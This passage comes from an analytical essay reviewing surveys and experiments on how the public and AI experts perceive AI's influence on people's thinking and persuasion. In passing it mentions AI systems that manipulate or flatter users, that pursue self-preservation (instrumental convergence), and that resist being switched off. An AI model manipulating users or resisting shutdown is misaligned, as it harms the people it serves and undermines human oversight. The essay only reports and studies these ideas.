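Purcell and colleagues also asked how acceptable it was to use each tool. An extra ten points of acceptability went with about eight more points of expected use among people rating themselves, but only three or four among people rating others. The researchers conclude that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly, in ways that they themselves consider unacceptable. A more charitable explanation is that people's standards govern only their own behaviour, so a sensible forecast of strangers' behaviour would depend less on those standards even if the forecaster thought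 well of strangers. Participants in fact rated other people's use as slightly more acceptable than their own, at 58 against 53, which suggests that they held themselves to a stricter rule or wanted to appear to.

Purcell and colleagues also say that people overestimate how much others use these tools, but they did not record anyone's actual use. Their averages show that people's expectations about their own use are inconsistent with their expectations about others' use. People may have exaggerated others' use or played down their own because it felt a little like cheating.

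### A contrary result on misinformation

Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable*, collected 726 questionnaire responses about AI-generated misinformation and found that people saw themselves as easily influenced too. The more influence people perceived, on themselves or on others, the more inclined they were to take corrective action, which in this field usually means actions such as challenging a false post or warning friends about it. Perceived influence had no significant relationship with restrictive action. This counts against Davison's idea, since people did not exempt themselves and their sense of danger did not lead them to favour restrictions.

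The subject matter may explain the difference. In Chen and Chiu's online experiment, people read health messages written by AI or by humans. The gap between self and others was wider among people with more knowledge of AI and more confidence in checking information, and narrower when judging the messages took more mental effort. People who struggle to spot a fake are reminded that they can be fooled, which doesn't happen when they chat with a helpful assistant. It is also probably less embarrassing to admit being taken in by a realistic fake than to admit that a chatbot has changed one's politics. Fu and Li's result is therefore good evidence that the third-person effect is not universal, but weak evidence about everyday chatbot use.

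Chen and Chiu also found that short lessons narrowed the gap and made people better at telling AI-written messages from human ones, so people can improve at detection without feeling more superior to others. The most effective lesson showed people how messages play on emotions.

### Do people underrate themselves or overrate others' gullibility?

Davison ended his paper by asking whether people overestimate the effects of messages on others or underestimate the effects on themselves. The Elon poll contains evidence for both.

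Several of the users' answers suggest that chatbots influence them a fair amount. Fifty-six percent thought AI models were smarter than themselves, 43% used chatbots for major decisions, and 73% followed their recommendations at least sometimes. In an early 2026 poll described in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 60% of voters were confident that they could tell whether something was AI-generated. Even if they can, they may not notice when a chatbot is influencing them. Experiments would have to test whether they do.

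Two-thirds of users said they checked chatbots' answers against other sources, and 51% had stopped using a chatbot because it performed badly. Yet half of all adults lacked confidence that most people would use AI appropriately. If users described their habits accurately, the public is more careful than it thinks. That would not be surprising, because people know when they doubt or check an answer themselves, but they mostly see other people's pasted answers, or news stories about someone who believed a chatbot and was harmed. But users may have exaggerated how often they check, in which case the two-thirds figure would be evidence that people overrate themselves.

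If people underestimate how easily AI could influence them, the worry is more serious, because those who feel safest would see no reason to take precautions. If they overestimate how easily it influences others, the worry is less serious, because part of the alarm in the polls would reflect a low opinion of other people. Respondents may also be right about both, if they were thinking of children or a minority of very heavy users when they answered about "people".

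A better poll could measure the gap between people's fears for their own minds and for other people's. Pollsters would ask a random half of the sample whether AI will make their own critical thinking better or worse over the next five years, and ask the other half the same about adults like them. To find out who is mistaken, researchers would also have to measure AI's actual effect. They could record people's opinions on an issue, randomly assign some to discuss it with a chatbot that leans one way and the rest to talk to the same chatbot about something else, and then record their opinions again. Those who heard the slanted views would then estimate how far the chatbot had moved their own opinions and those of the average participant.

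Suppose participants estimate that AI shifted their own views by two points on a 100-point scale and other people's by six. If the measured average was six, they underestimated the effect on themselves. If it was two, they overestimated the effect on others, and if it was four, they did some of each. Researchers could run this experiment in an afternoon. To answer the same question about thinking skills, they would have to vary people's access to AI for months, test them without it, and compare the results with what those people had predicted for themselves and for others at the start.

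## How do experts' views differ from the public's, and why?

AI experts expect much more good from AI than the public does, but they share some of the public's worries about how it will affect people's thinking. They are at least as concerned as the public about false information and AI-written news, but much less likely to believe that AI will make people lazy or lonely. People who dismiss the public's fears because experts are calmer are therefore describing experts' views correctly for only some of these fears.

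### The same questions put to both groups

In the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compare surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, who answered many of the same questions in the second half of 2024. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and keeping those who confirmed that they lived in the United States and worked on AI or something related. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. There is no census of AI experts to weight the sample against, so the expert figures describe only the people who replied.

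| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
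| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

Experts and the public are 39 percentage points apart on AI's effect on the country. The gap is 20 points on human connection and disappears on bias, and experts are slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information. Experts are generally optimistic about AI, but not about its effect on elections and news, where mass persuasion would do the most damage. Only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to be good for elections, and few in either group expected it to be good for the news.

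General optimism alone doesn't explain the experts' views. Sixty-two percent of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

None of these questions is directly about influence on thought. The one about inaccurate information comes closest, because a chatbot's mistake can change what a person believes. But an expert who worries about errors may have no opinion about people losing thinking skills.

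### What researchers say about manipulation

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, and has asked them specifically about manipulation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. According to DailyAI, more than 70% of them were concerned about the manipulation of public opinion, and 86% about deepfakes. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, so most of them evidently thought manipulation deserved attention without expecting a catastrophe.

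The survey had no matching sample of the public, so it cannot measure how far researchers' views differ from the public's. It also let researchers express concern about every item on a list, which tends to produce high figures. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reports on the next edition of the survey. That edition is the newest, but its answers date from 2024 and so reflect researchers' views from about two years ago.

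Experts' priorities are clearer when they have to choose between concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities were just behind, both at 21.6%.

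Each expert picked three of 24 risks, so if they had picked at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. Disinformation and influence was chosen more often than that, but nearly four in five experts left it out of their top three. Concern was spread thinly over many subjects, and no fear about AI came close to a consensus.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only 20th for severity. All the experts could choose it as a concern, while only specialists in that area rated its severity. The people who knew the subject best placed it near the bottom, whereas experts in other areas were more inclined to worry about it. The paper suggests that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that experts may care about something the severity scale did not capture.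 The second reason is plausible here, because a gradual loss of skill will look mild on any scale that also includes weapons.

### A gloomier set of experts

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared the views of 76 AI practitioners from universities and companies with those of 212 members of the public. They gathered the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people exchange survey responses. Most participants were European. Among the public, 83% took a negative view of AI's present effect on society, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the longer term, such as the next ten years, the figures were 77% and 51%. The practitioners' five-point rise amounts to about four people, so it is weak evidence that they expect things to get worse.

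The public and practitioners both judged AI's effect on information integrity (how reliable and trustworthy information is) more harshly than its effect on any other area listed. They also agreed on which areas AI was helping and which it was harming, but 56% of the public thought AI did no net good in any of the areas, compared with 21% of practitioners.

Only a third of Loakman and Lin's practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. The surveys differed in continent, year, wording and type of expert, and Loakman and Lin's sample of practitioners was small (76 volunteers). Still, the 23-point gap between the two groups of experts is as large as the gap between Loakman and Lin's practitioners and their public, of whom 10% were favourable. Reports of expert opinion on AI should therefore say which experts they mean.

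### How the psychometric model measures the gap

A poll can show that experts are more positive about AI than the public, but not why. Experts might see less danger in AI, consider it more useful, or see the same danger and mind it less. The psychometric model of risk can separate these possibilities. Researchers describe a hazard, ask people to rate it on several scales, and use statistics to work out how the ratings relate to one another. Psychologists have used the method since the 1970s, on subjects including nuclear energy and genetically modified food.

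Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied it to AI. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or be in ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 on how likely they were, how much personal risk they carried, how useful they would be, and how negative or positive they would be overall, which the paper calls value. The six-point scales had no neutral midpoint, and the ratings were converted to a range of -1 to 1.

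The public sample was 1,100 people recruited through a panel to resemble the German population. The experts were 119 academics, mostly in Germany, whom the researchers reached through their own networks and by writing to authors and conference speakers. Their median experience with AI was five years, and 11 of them claimed no more than basic knowledge. These were the average ratings:

| Rating | Experts | Public |
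|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.252 | 0.127 |
| Personal risk | 0.193 | 0.347 |
| Benefit | 0.153 | -0.052 |
| Value | -0.040 | -0.197 |

Even the experts viewed these futures slightly negatively on average, partly because the list includes loneliness, surveillance and the end of humanity. A different list would have changed both groups' averages, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the averages themselves.

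Brauner and colleagues then calculated how well each person's ratings of risk and benefit predicted the value they gave. For each group, this produced an equation:

Public: value = -0.036 - 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts: value = -0.101 - 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The number at the start of each equation is the predicted value for someone who rates both risk and benefit at zero. The other two numbers are the weights for risk and benefit. If a member of the public rates the risk 0.1 higher, the predicted value falls by about 0.036, while for an expert it falls by about 0.020. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight. This does not by itself show that experts view AI more favourably because they care less about its dangers.

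Some arithmetic on the published figures, which Brauner and colleagues do not do themselves, points to a different explanation. Suppose the experts kept their own equation but saw exactly as much risk and as little benefit as the public did:

value = -0.101 - 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (-0.052) = -0.101 - 0.068 - 0.032 = -0.201

If the experts had rated AI's risks and benefits as the public did, they would have been just as negative about AI as the public, whose score was -0.197. Applying the public's equation to the experts' ratings gives about 0.00, slightly more favourable than the experts' actual score of -0.04. At the average ratings, the gap therefore comes from how much risk and benefit each group sees. The experts give risk less weight, but their equation starts from a lower number, and these two differences roughly cancel out.

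By the same equations, the difference in benefit ratings explains about four-fifths of the gap in value, or nearly three-quarters if the public's weights are used instead of the experts'. The groups differ by 0.154 on risk and 0.205 on benefit, and multiplying these differences by the experts' weights gives contributions of 0.030 and 0.128 to the gap. In this study, then, experts and the public disagree more about whether AI is of any use to ordinary people than about its risks, although discussions of public opinion tend to concentrate on why people are so afraid of it.

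This result holds only near the averages. For somebody who rates the risk at 0.8 and the benefit at zero, the public's equation gives -0.32 and the experts' gives -0.26, so the difference in weights starts to matter among people who are very alarmed. That difference is also uncertain. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people, the weight on risk was almost the same for the public (0.504) and the experts (0.483). An expert who considers one scenario riskier than another apparently marks it down about as much as a member of the public would.

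### The scenarios about thinking and influence

Several of the 71 scenarios concern influence on thought or something close to it. The experts' average comes before the public's in each cell below.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Personal risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes society lazy | -0.04 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.38 | -0.27 / -0.36 |
| leads to personal loneliness | -0.22 / 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.40 | -0.48 / -0.44 |
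| controls what and how we learn | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.38 | -0.12 / -0.17 |
| controls what messages we receive | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.56 | -0.40 / -0.41 |
| independently writes news | 0.81 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.50 | -0.39 / -0.23 |
| advises me in uncertain times | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.03 |

The 119 experts each rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so each scenario was rated by only about 25 experts. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 on a single scenario could easily be due to chance. The larger differences, such as those on laziness and loneliness, deserve more confidence, especially because Pew found something similar with a much bigger sample.

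Experts and the public dislike the idea of a lazy or lonely society about equally, but they disagree about how likely each outcome is. The public thinks both are more likely than not, while experts consider loneliness unlikely and are close to neutral on laziness. Research on AI users could in principle settle this disagreement, because it is about how people will behave.

Experts worry more than the public about AI that writes the news, which they consider more likely, more risky and more negative. The two groups give nearly the same value to AI that controls what messages people receive. So academic AI researchers' views offer no reassurance to people who fear that a few systems will come to control what people read and hear.

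Oddly, experts rated AI control over "what and how we learn" as mildly useful (0.18) but still negative overall. Perhaps some imagined a tutor that adapts to each pupil while others imagined state propaganda. The scenario's short wording fits both, and the word "controls" would make even a good tutor sound sinister. For the plainer statement that AI "teaches students", experts gave a positive value (0.22) and the public a negative one (-0.12).

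### Does the public worry because it knows less?

The obvious explanation for the gap is that experts understand AI and the public doesn't, and some evidence supports this. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Crockett and others in which computer science students and the general public differed clearly in their trust in AI and in how risky they thought it was. Education appeared to raise trust. Knowledge of current systems probably also explains why experts rated "destroys humanity" as very unlikely, at -0.76, while the public rated it -0.20.

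But learning more about AI does not reliably make people calmer. Brauner and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Lee and others, which found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to consider AI riskier. About 30% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents worked in technology but not in AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. With only about 64 people in that group, a modest difference is still possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

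Local politicians in the United States became more pessimistic about AI as it became more familiar. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials in counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022, and about 500 again a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The share expecting AI's effects over the rest of the century to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Most officials expected more misinformation over the coming decades (69%) and worse mental health (63%), and 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI.

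The public worries more about AI than experts do, but in one survey it expected slower progress, so its worry doesn't come from overestimating how fast AI is advancing. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 2037 among the public. People can fear a technology without expecting much of it. Someone who thinks chatbots are mediocre, for example, may find it all the more depressing to watch others depend on them.

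Experts also differ in what they know about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning, which means training computers on data. He asked how well they knew several AI safety concepts and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

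The experts who were least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't come across the research, rather than because they have read it and disagree.

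Field's evidence is suggestive at best. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Only about one in ten of the people he invited took part. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who already fear a catastrophe have good reason to read about how one might happen. Field tested whether reading changes minds by randomly giving participants one of four texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. If ignorance were the main reason for experts' calm, one might have expected a larger effect, although a short text can teach only a little.

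Field's survey was about catastrophe, so it does not show that better-informed experts worry more about AI's influence on thought. But it does make it harder to assume that expertise is a single thing that experts have and the public lacks, and that it would reassure anyone who had it.

### Values, personal benefit and trust

Experts and the public might also want different things, and research on older technologies supports this. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2007 comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which the two groups perceived risk differently because of value judgements as well as gaps in knowledge. Studies of nuclear waste reached similar conclusions.

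Experts and the public seem to have fairly similar values when they judge whole AI outcomes, but they agree less about how likely those outcomes are. Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between the two groups' ratings of how good each outcome would be was 0.855, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For likelihood, it was 0.734.

Values may still affect what people call useful. Experts gave the statement that AI "creates valuable works of art that are traded for money" a benefit rating of 0.04, while the public gave it -0.38. Those who rated it low may have thought that art without an artist is pointless, since they probably did not doubt that a machine could make a picture somebody would buy. Loakman and Lin found a sharper conflict over whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available material without explicit consent. Thirty-one percent of practitioners were in favour,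 but only 4% of the public.

Differing interests could equally explain that disagreement. Loakman and Lin point out that many AI jobs pay very well and that easier access to data helps the people who hold them. The public supplies much of the data and hears that AI may take its jobs. In Pew's surveys, experts were three times as likely as the public to expect a personal benefit from AI, and less than half as likely to be highly concerned about job losses. In Brauner and colleagues' study, experts rated the benefit of AI helping with their own tasks at 0.76, while the public rated it at 0.29.

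Of the explanations, personal benefit fits the data best, because most of the gap in how experts and the public value AI came from their ratings of its benefits. This explanation doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. A researcher who uses AI every day to write code sees it working, while a warehouse worker may know it mainly as the system that answers when he calls his bank. The heaviest AI users in the Annenberg surveys were also the most hopeful about AI in education. But people who like AI are more likely to choose a career in it, and it isn't possible to tell from these surveys how much of the experts' optimism came before the job.

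Self-interest could explain experts' general optimism about AI, but it doesn't predict which fears they share with the public. If experts were protecting their industry, we would expect them to play down its products' faults. Yet 70% of Pew's experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

Differences in trust are too small to account for the 39-point gap between experts and the public over AI's effect on the country. Fifty-three percent of Pew's experts lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. Majorities of both groups worried more about too little regulation than about too much, and 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Experts differed more from each other on trust than they did from the public. Sixty percent of experts at universities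 had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

### Who counts as an expert?

The experts in these surveys do not resemble the population, but the difference in gender balance explains only part of the gap in views. In Pew's sample, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had each answered as they did, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general population, of whom 22% expected a positive effect.

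An expert's job makes a larger difference on some questions. Field asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The average was 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among other academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Safety researchers were only about 9% of his sample, and most came through the fellowship programme that funded the study, so their average is not very reliable. Even so, someone could make experts look alarmed or unalarmed about AI by choosing which ones to survey.

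Academics are not always more worried than researchers in industry. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at the companies, who are closest to the most advanced systems, were less doubtful than university researchers that this would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

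A sample of laypeople can be just as unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at an event at Harvard University, asked before it began, gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. AI researchers had put it at 5% when AI Impacts asked a very similar question in 2023. The study attributes the difference partly to self-selection among the attendees, and partly to the wording and to more than two years of progress in AI.

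### Are AI researchers experts on people?

AI researchers are well placed to judge some of the claims behind this fear. They know whether a company can give a chatbot hidden instructions, whether a training method rewards flattery, and how often a model invents facts. They have no special training in judging whether a person will notice a slanted answer, or whether a student who has a chatbot write her essays will be worse at arguing three years later. Those are questions for psychologists, education researchers and people who study communication. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity; by the same reasoning, an expert in computer vision may not know much about adolescents.

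The survey results fit this division of knowledge. Experts are at least as worried as the public about what AI systems produce, such as inaccurate answers and automated news. They are less worried than the public that people will become lazy, lonely or less connected to each other. Even if working with AI all day has not made experts stupid, their experience is a poor guide to how it will affect a fourteen-year-old. Most of them learned to write and reason before chatbots existed, and they can often tell when a model is wrong.

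The public has no special authority on these questions either. People know their own habits and watch their own children, which gives their views some weight, but they also think worse of strangers than of themselves. Brauner and colleagues warn that experts' predictions tend to be only slightly more accurate than laypeople's when the subject is as uncertain as the future of a technology.

The Delphi study comes closest to asking the right people, since only specialists in overreliance rated its severity. Their ratings placed it 20th out of 24, which is probably the best expert reassurance available to anyone who fears for human skills. But the ranking is relative, and a risk near the bottom of a list that includes cyberattacks and the centralisation of power could still be serious.

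Experts can base their views about AI persuasion on experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that conversations with AI can measurably change people's beliefs, and that AI is often at least as persuasive as people who are not expert persuaders. It finds that evidence of AI's ability to produce manipulative content has grown since January 2025. It also cites theoretical work and simulations suggesting that the effects will stay limited, because persuasion is difficult and a message has to reach people to change their minds.

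## How do people outside the field respond to the warning?

People who do not work on AI tend to accept warnings about it, dismiss them as science fiction or alarmism, or suspect that they advertise the power of AI companies' products. Nobody seems to have measured how common each response is. Experiments show that warnings about catastrophe make people somewhat more worried about it, at least briefly. The experiments do not show how people respond to a warning that AI is changing how they think.

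### Acceptance, dismissal and suspicion

Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, fully accepts the worry. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout, poor sleep and the cost of her divorce. The hospital is short-staffed and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate. When she asks the chatbot whether to take them, it could use what she has told it to persuade her either way, and she cannot tell whether its answer serves her interests or the hospital's.

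Much of Lachman's concern is that chatbot conversations are private. Reporters can expose a dishonest political advertisement because many people see it, but only the user sees a chatbot's personalised pitch. Anthropic's researchers have studied real conversations, so Lachman goes too far when he says they are never audited. But outsiders would struggle to do the same without a company's cooperation.

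Prominent dismissals have tended to target warnings of extinction rather than warnings that AI will influence how people think. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) "fearmongering narratives". A week later, a Washington Post article called existential risk "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. The political scientist Emma Hoes used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced a paper on the subject in 2025. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement and calls the phrase "totally inappropriate".

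Nature's editors wanted people to discuss the risks AI poses today. Someone who agrees with them can still worry about AI's influence on thought, because a chatbot that flatters its users is one of those risks. The same person might well find the long-run argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* too speculative. Whether the worry sounds sensible or far-fetched therefore depends partly on which form of it people hear.

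Some people also reply that others may be easy to manipulate, but that they themselves are not. They may point out that they hang up on telephone scammers, skip advertisements and have never felt that a chatbot was another mind. They may be right about themselves, but refusing an obvious sales pitch is easier than noticing a slant in an answer they asked for. People also tend to think that others are more easily influenced than themselves (the third-person effect), so many would give this reply whether or not it was true.

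Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow, who discussed it in a 2021 post. Doctorow says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, keeps trying to sell investors a "mind-control ray", his phrase for the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. By Vinsel's reasoning, critics who repeat such a claim as a warning help the company promote it.

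Critics have made a similar argument about warnings of AI catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2023 article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender for the view that talk of existential risk suits technology companies. Doctorow's argument is more relevant to influence, because he doubts that AI has the power over minds that its critics fear.

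Part of Lachman's article fits Vinsel's description. Lachman reports that vendors "suggest" their systems can gauge a user's emotional state from text, voice or facial expressions. He then warns that such systems could exploit people who are lonely or angry, but he mentions no independent test of whether the systems can gauge emotions.

Vinsel's argument is a good reason to ask who made a claim and what they were selling, but it can't show that the claim is false, because a company can profit from saying something true. It also doesn't apply well to research by people with nothing to sell, and university researchers have run their own experiments on AI persuasion. To work as advertising, the warning would also have to appeal to the company's customers. A political campaign might pay more for a chatbot that changes minds, but a student looking for homework help would probably prefer one that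 doesn't.

### What happens when people hear a warning

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. On March 11, 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

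About 180 people attended the talk, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the anonymous answers of the 89 who completed the same survey before and after it. Among other things, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper, and one of them was the speaker, so he was helping to assess his own talk.

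The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was. The people who moved most were those who knew least about the subject:

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
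|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The table omits the one person who had heard nothing about the argument. The "experts" were self-described, and the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people, so the survey is poor evidence that expertise protects anyone from persuasion.

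The pattern may arise because an argument has most effect the first time people hear it. If that effect were permanent, though, people who had heard the argument most often should have arrived with higher estimates, and all the groups arrived with similar ones. The effect may wear off, or newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may already be unusually worried. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it had no comparison group and ended the same evening. Some people may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, even in an anonymous poll.

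Hoes and Gilardi avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different messages. They were testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

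Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than to cause a catastrophe.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear when they repeated the test with 4,800 new participants.

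These experiments only partly address the complaint. People can express concern about every risk in a questionnaire, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in the press and in parliament, even if no individual reader becomes less worried about bias.

The Harvard survey and the headline experiments tested warnings about catastrophe, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on warnings that AI will influence how people think. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested how campaigners could mobilise the public over AI, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages. In each set, they picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for example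 by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. One mental health message expressed something close to the fear of AI influence: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as most persuasive about as often as least persuasive.

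That result is weak evidence against warnings about influence. The message describes a person losing touch with reality, which is much more extreme than a voter's opinions shifting a little, and people may have disliked its storytelling style more than its subject. The method also only compares messages with one another, so a message can lose to one about jobs and still convince nearly everyone who reads it.

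Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why people don't act on warnings of extinction: they avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to relate the danger to. The first two hardly apply to influence on thought, but the third can apply even to the many people who now use chatbots. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think in a certain way. People who haven't noticed the influence have no experience of it to relate a warning to.

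*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that news of suicides linked to chatbots produced far more Google searches than discussion of extinction ever did, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose at the time of the coverage in August 2025. These data show how much a recognisable victim matters, and gradual influence on opinion rarely produces one.

### How a research result became "65% more persuasive"

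Lachman writes that studies show personalised AI content to be "65 per cent more persuasive" than messages from humans or from AI that does not personalise, but he names no study. The most likely source is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment that made the same comparisons and reports a very similar number with a different meaning.

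Researchers recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant was randomly assigned a side and debated either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

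The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Compared with people who had debated a human without such information, those who had debated GPT-4 with access to their details had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. To make the result easier to understand, the researchers also expressed it as a probability, which matches this calculation:

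1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties, against 50% expected by chance. Counting ties, it won a smaller share of all comparisons. If 40 of every 100 comparisons were ties, for example, GPT-4 would win about 39 and the human about 21.

"65 per cent more persuasive" suggests that AI moved people's opinions 1.65 times as far as humans did. The experiment cannot support any such figure, because human opponents tended to move people away from their own side. Participants generally came away more attached to the side the researchers had told them to defend, except when they faced GPT-4 with access to their personal information. In a simpler analysis, this personalised GPT-4 shifted people 0.36 points further towards its side on the five-point scale than humans did, and some of that difference arose because the human opponents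 pushed people away.

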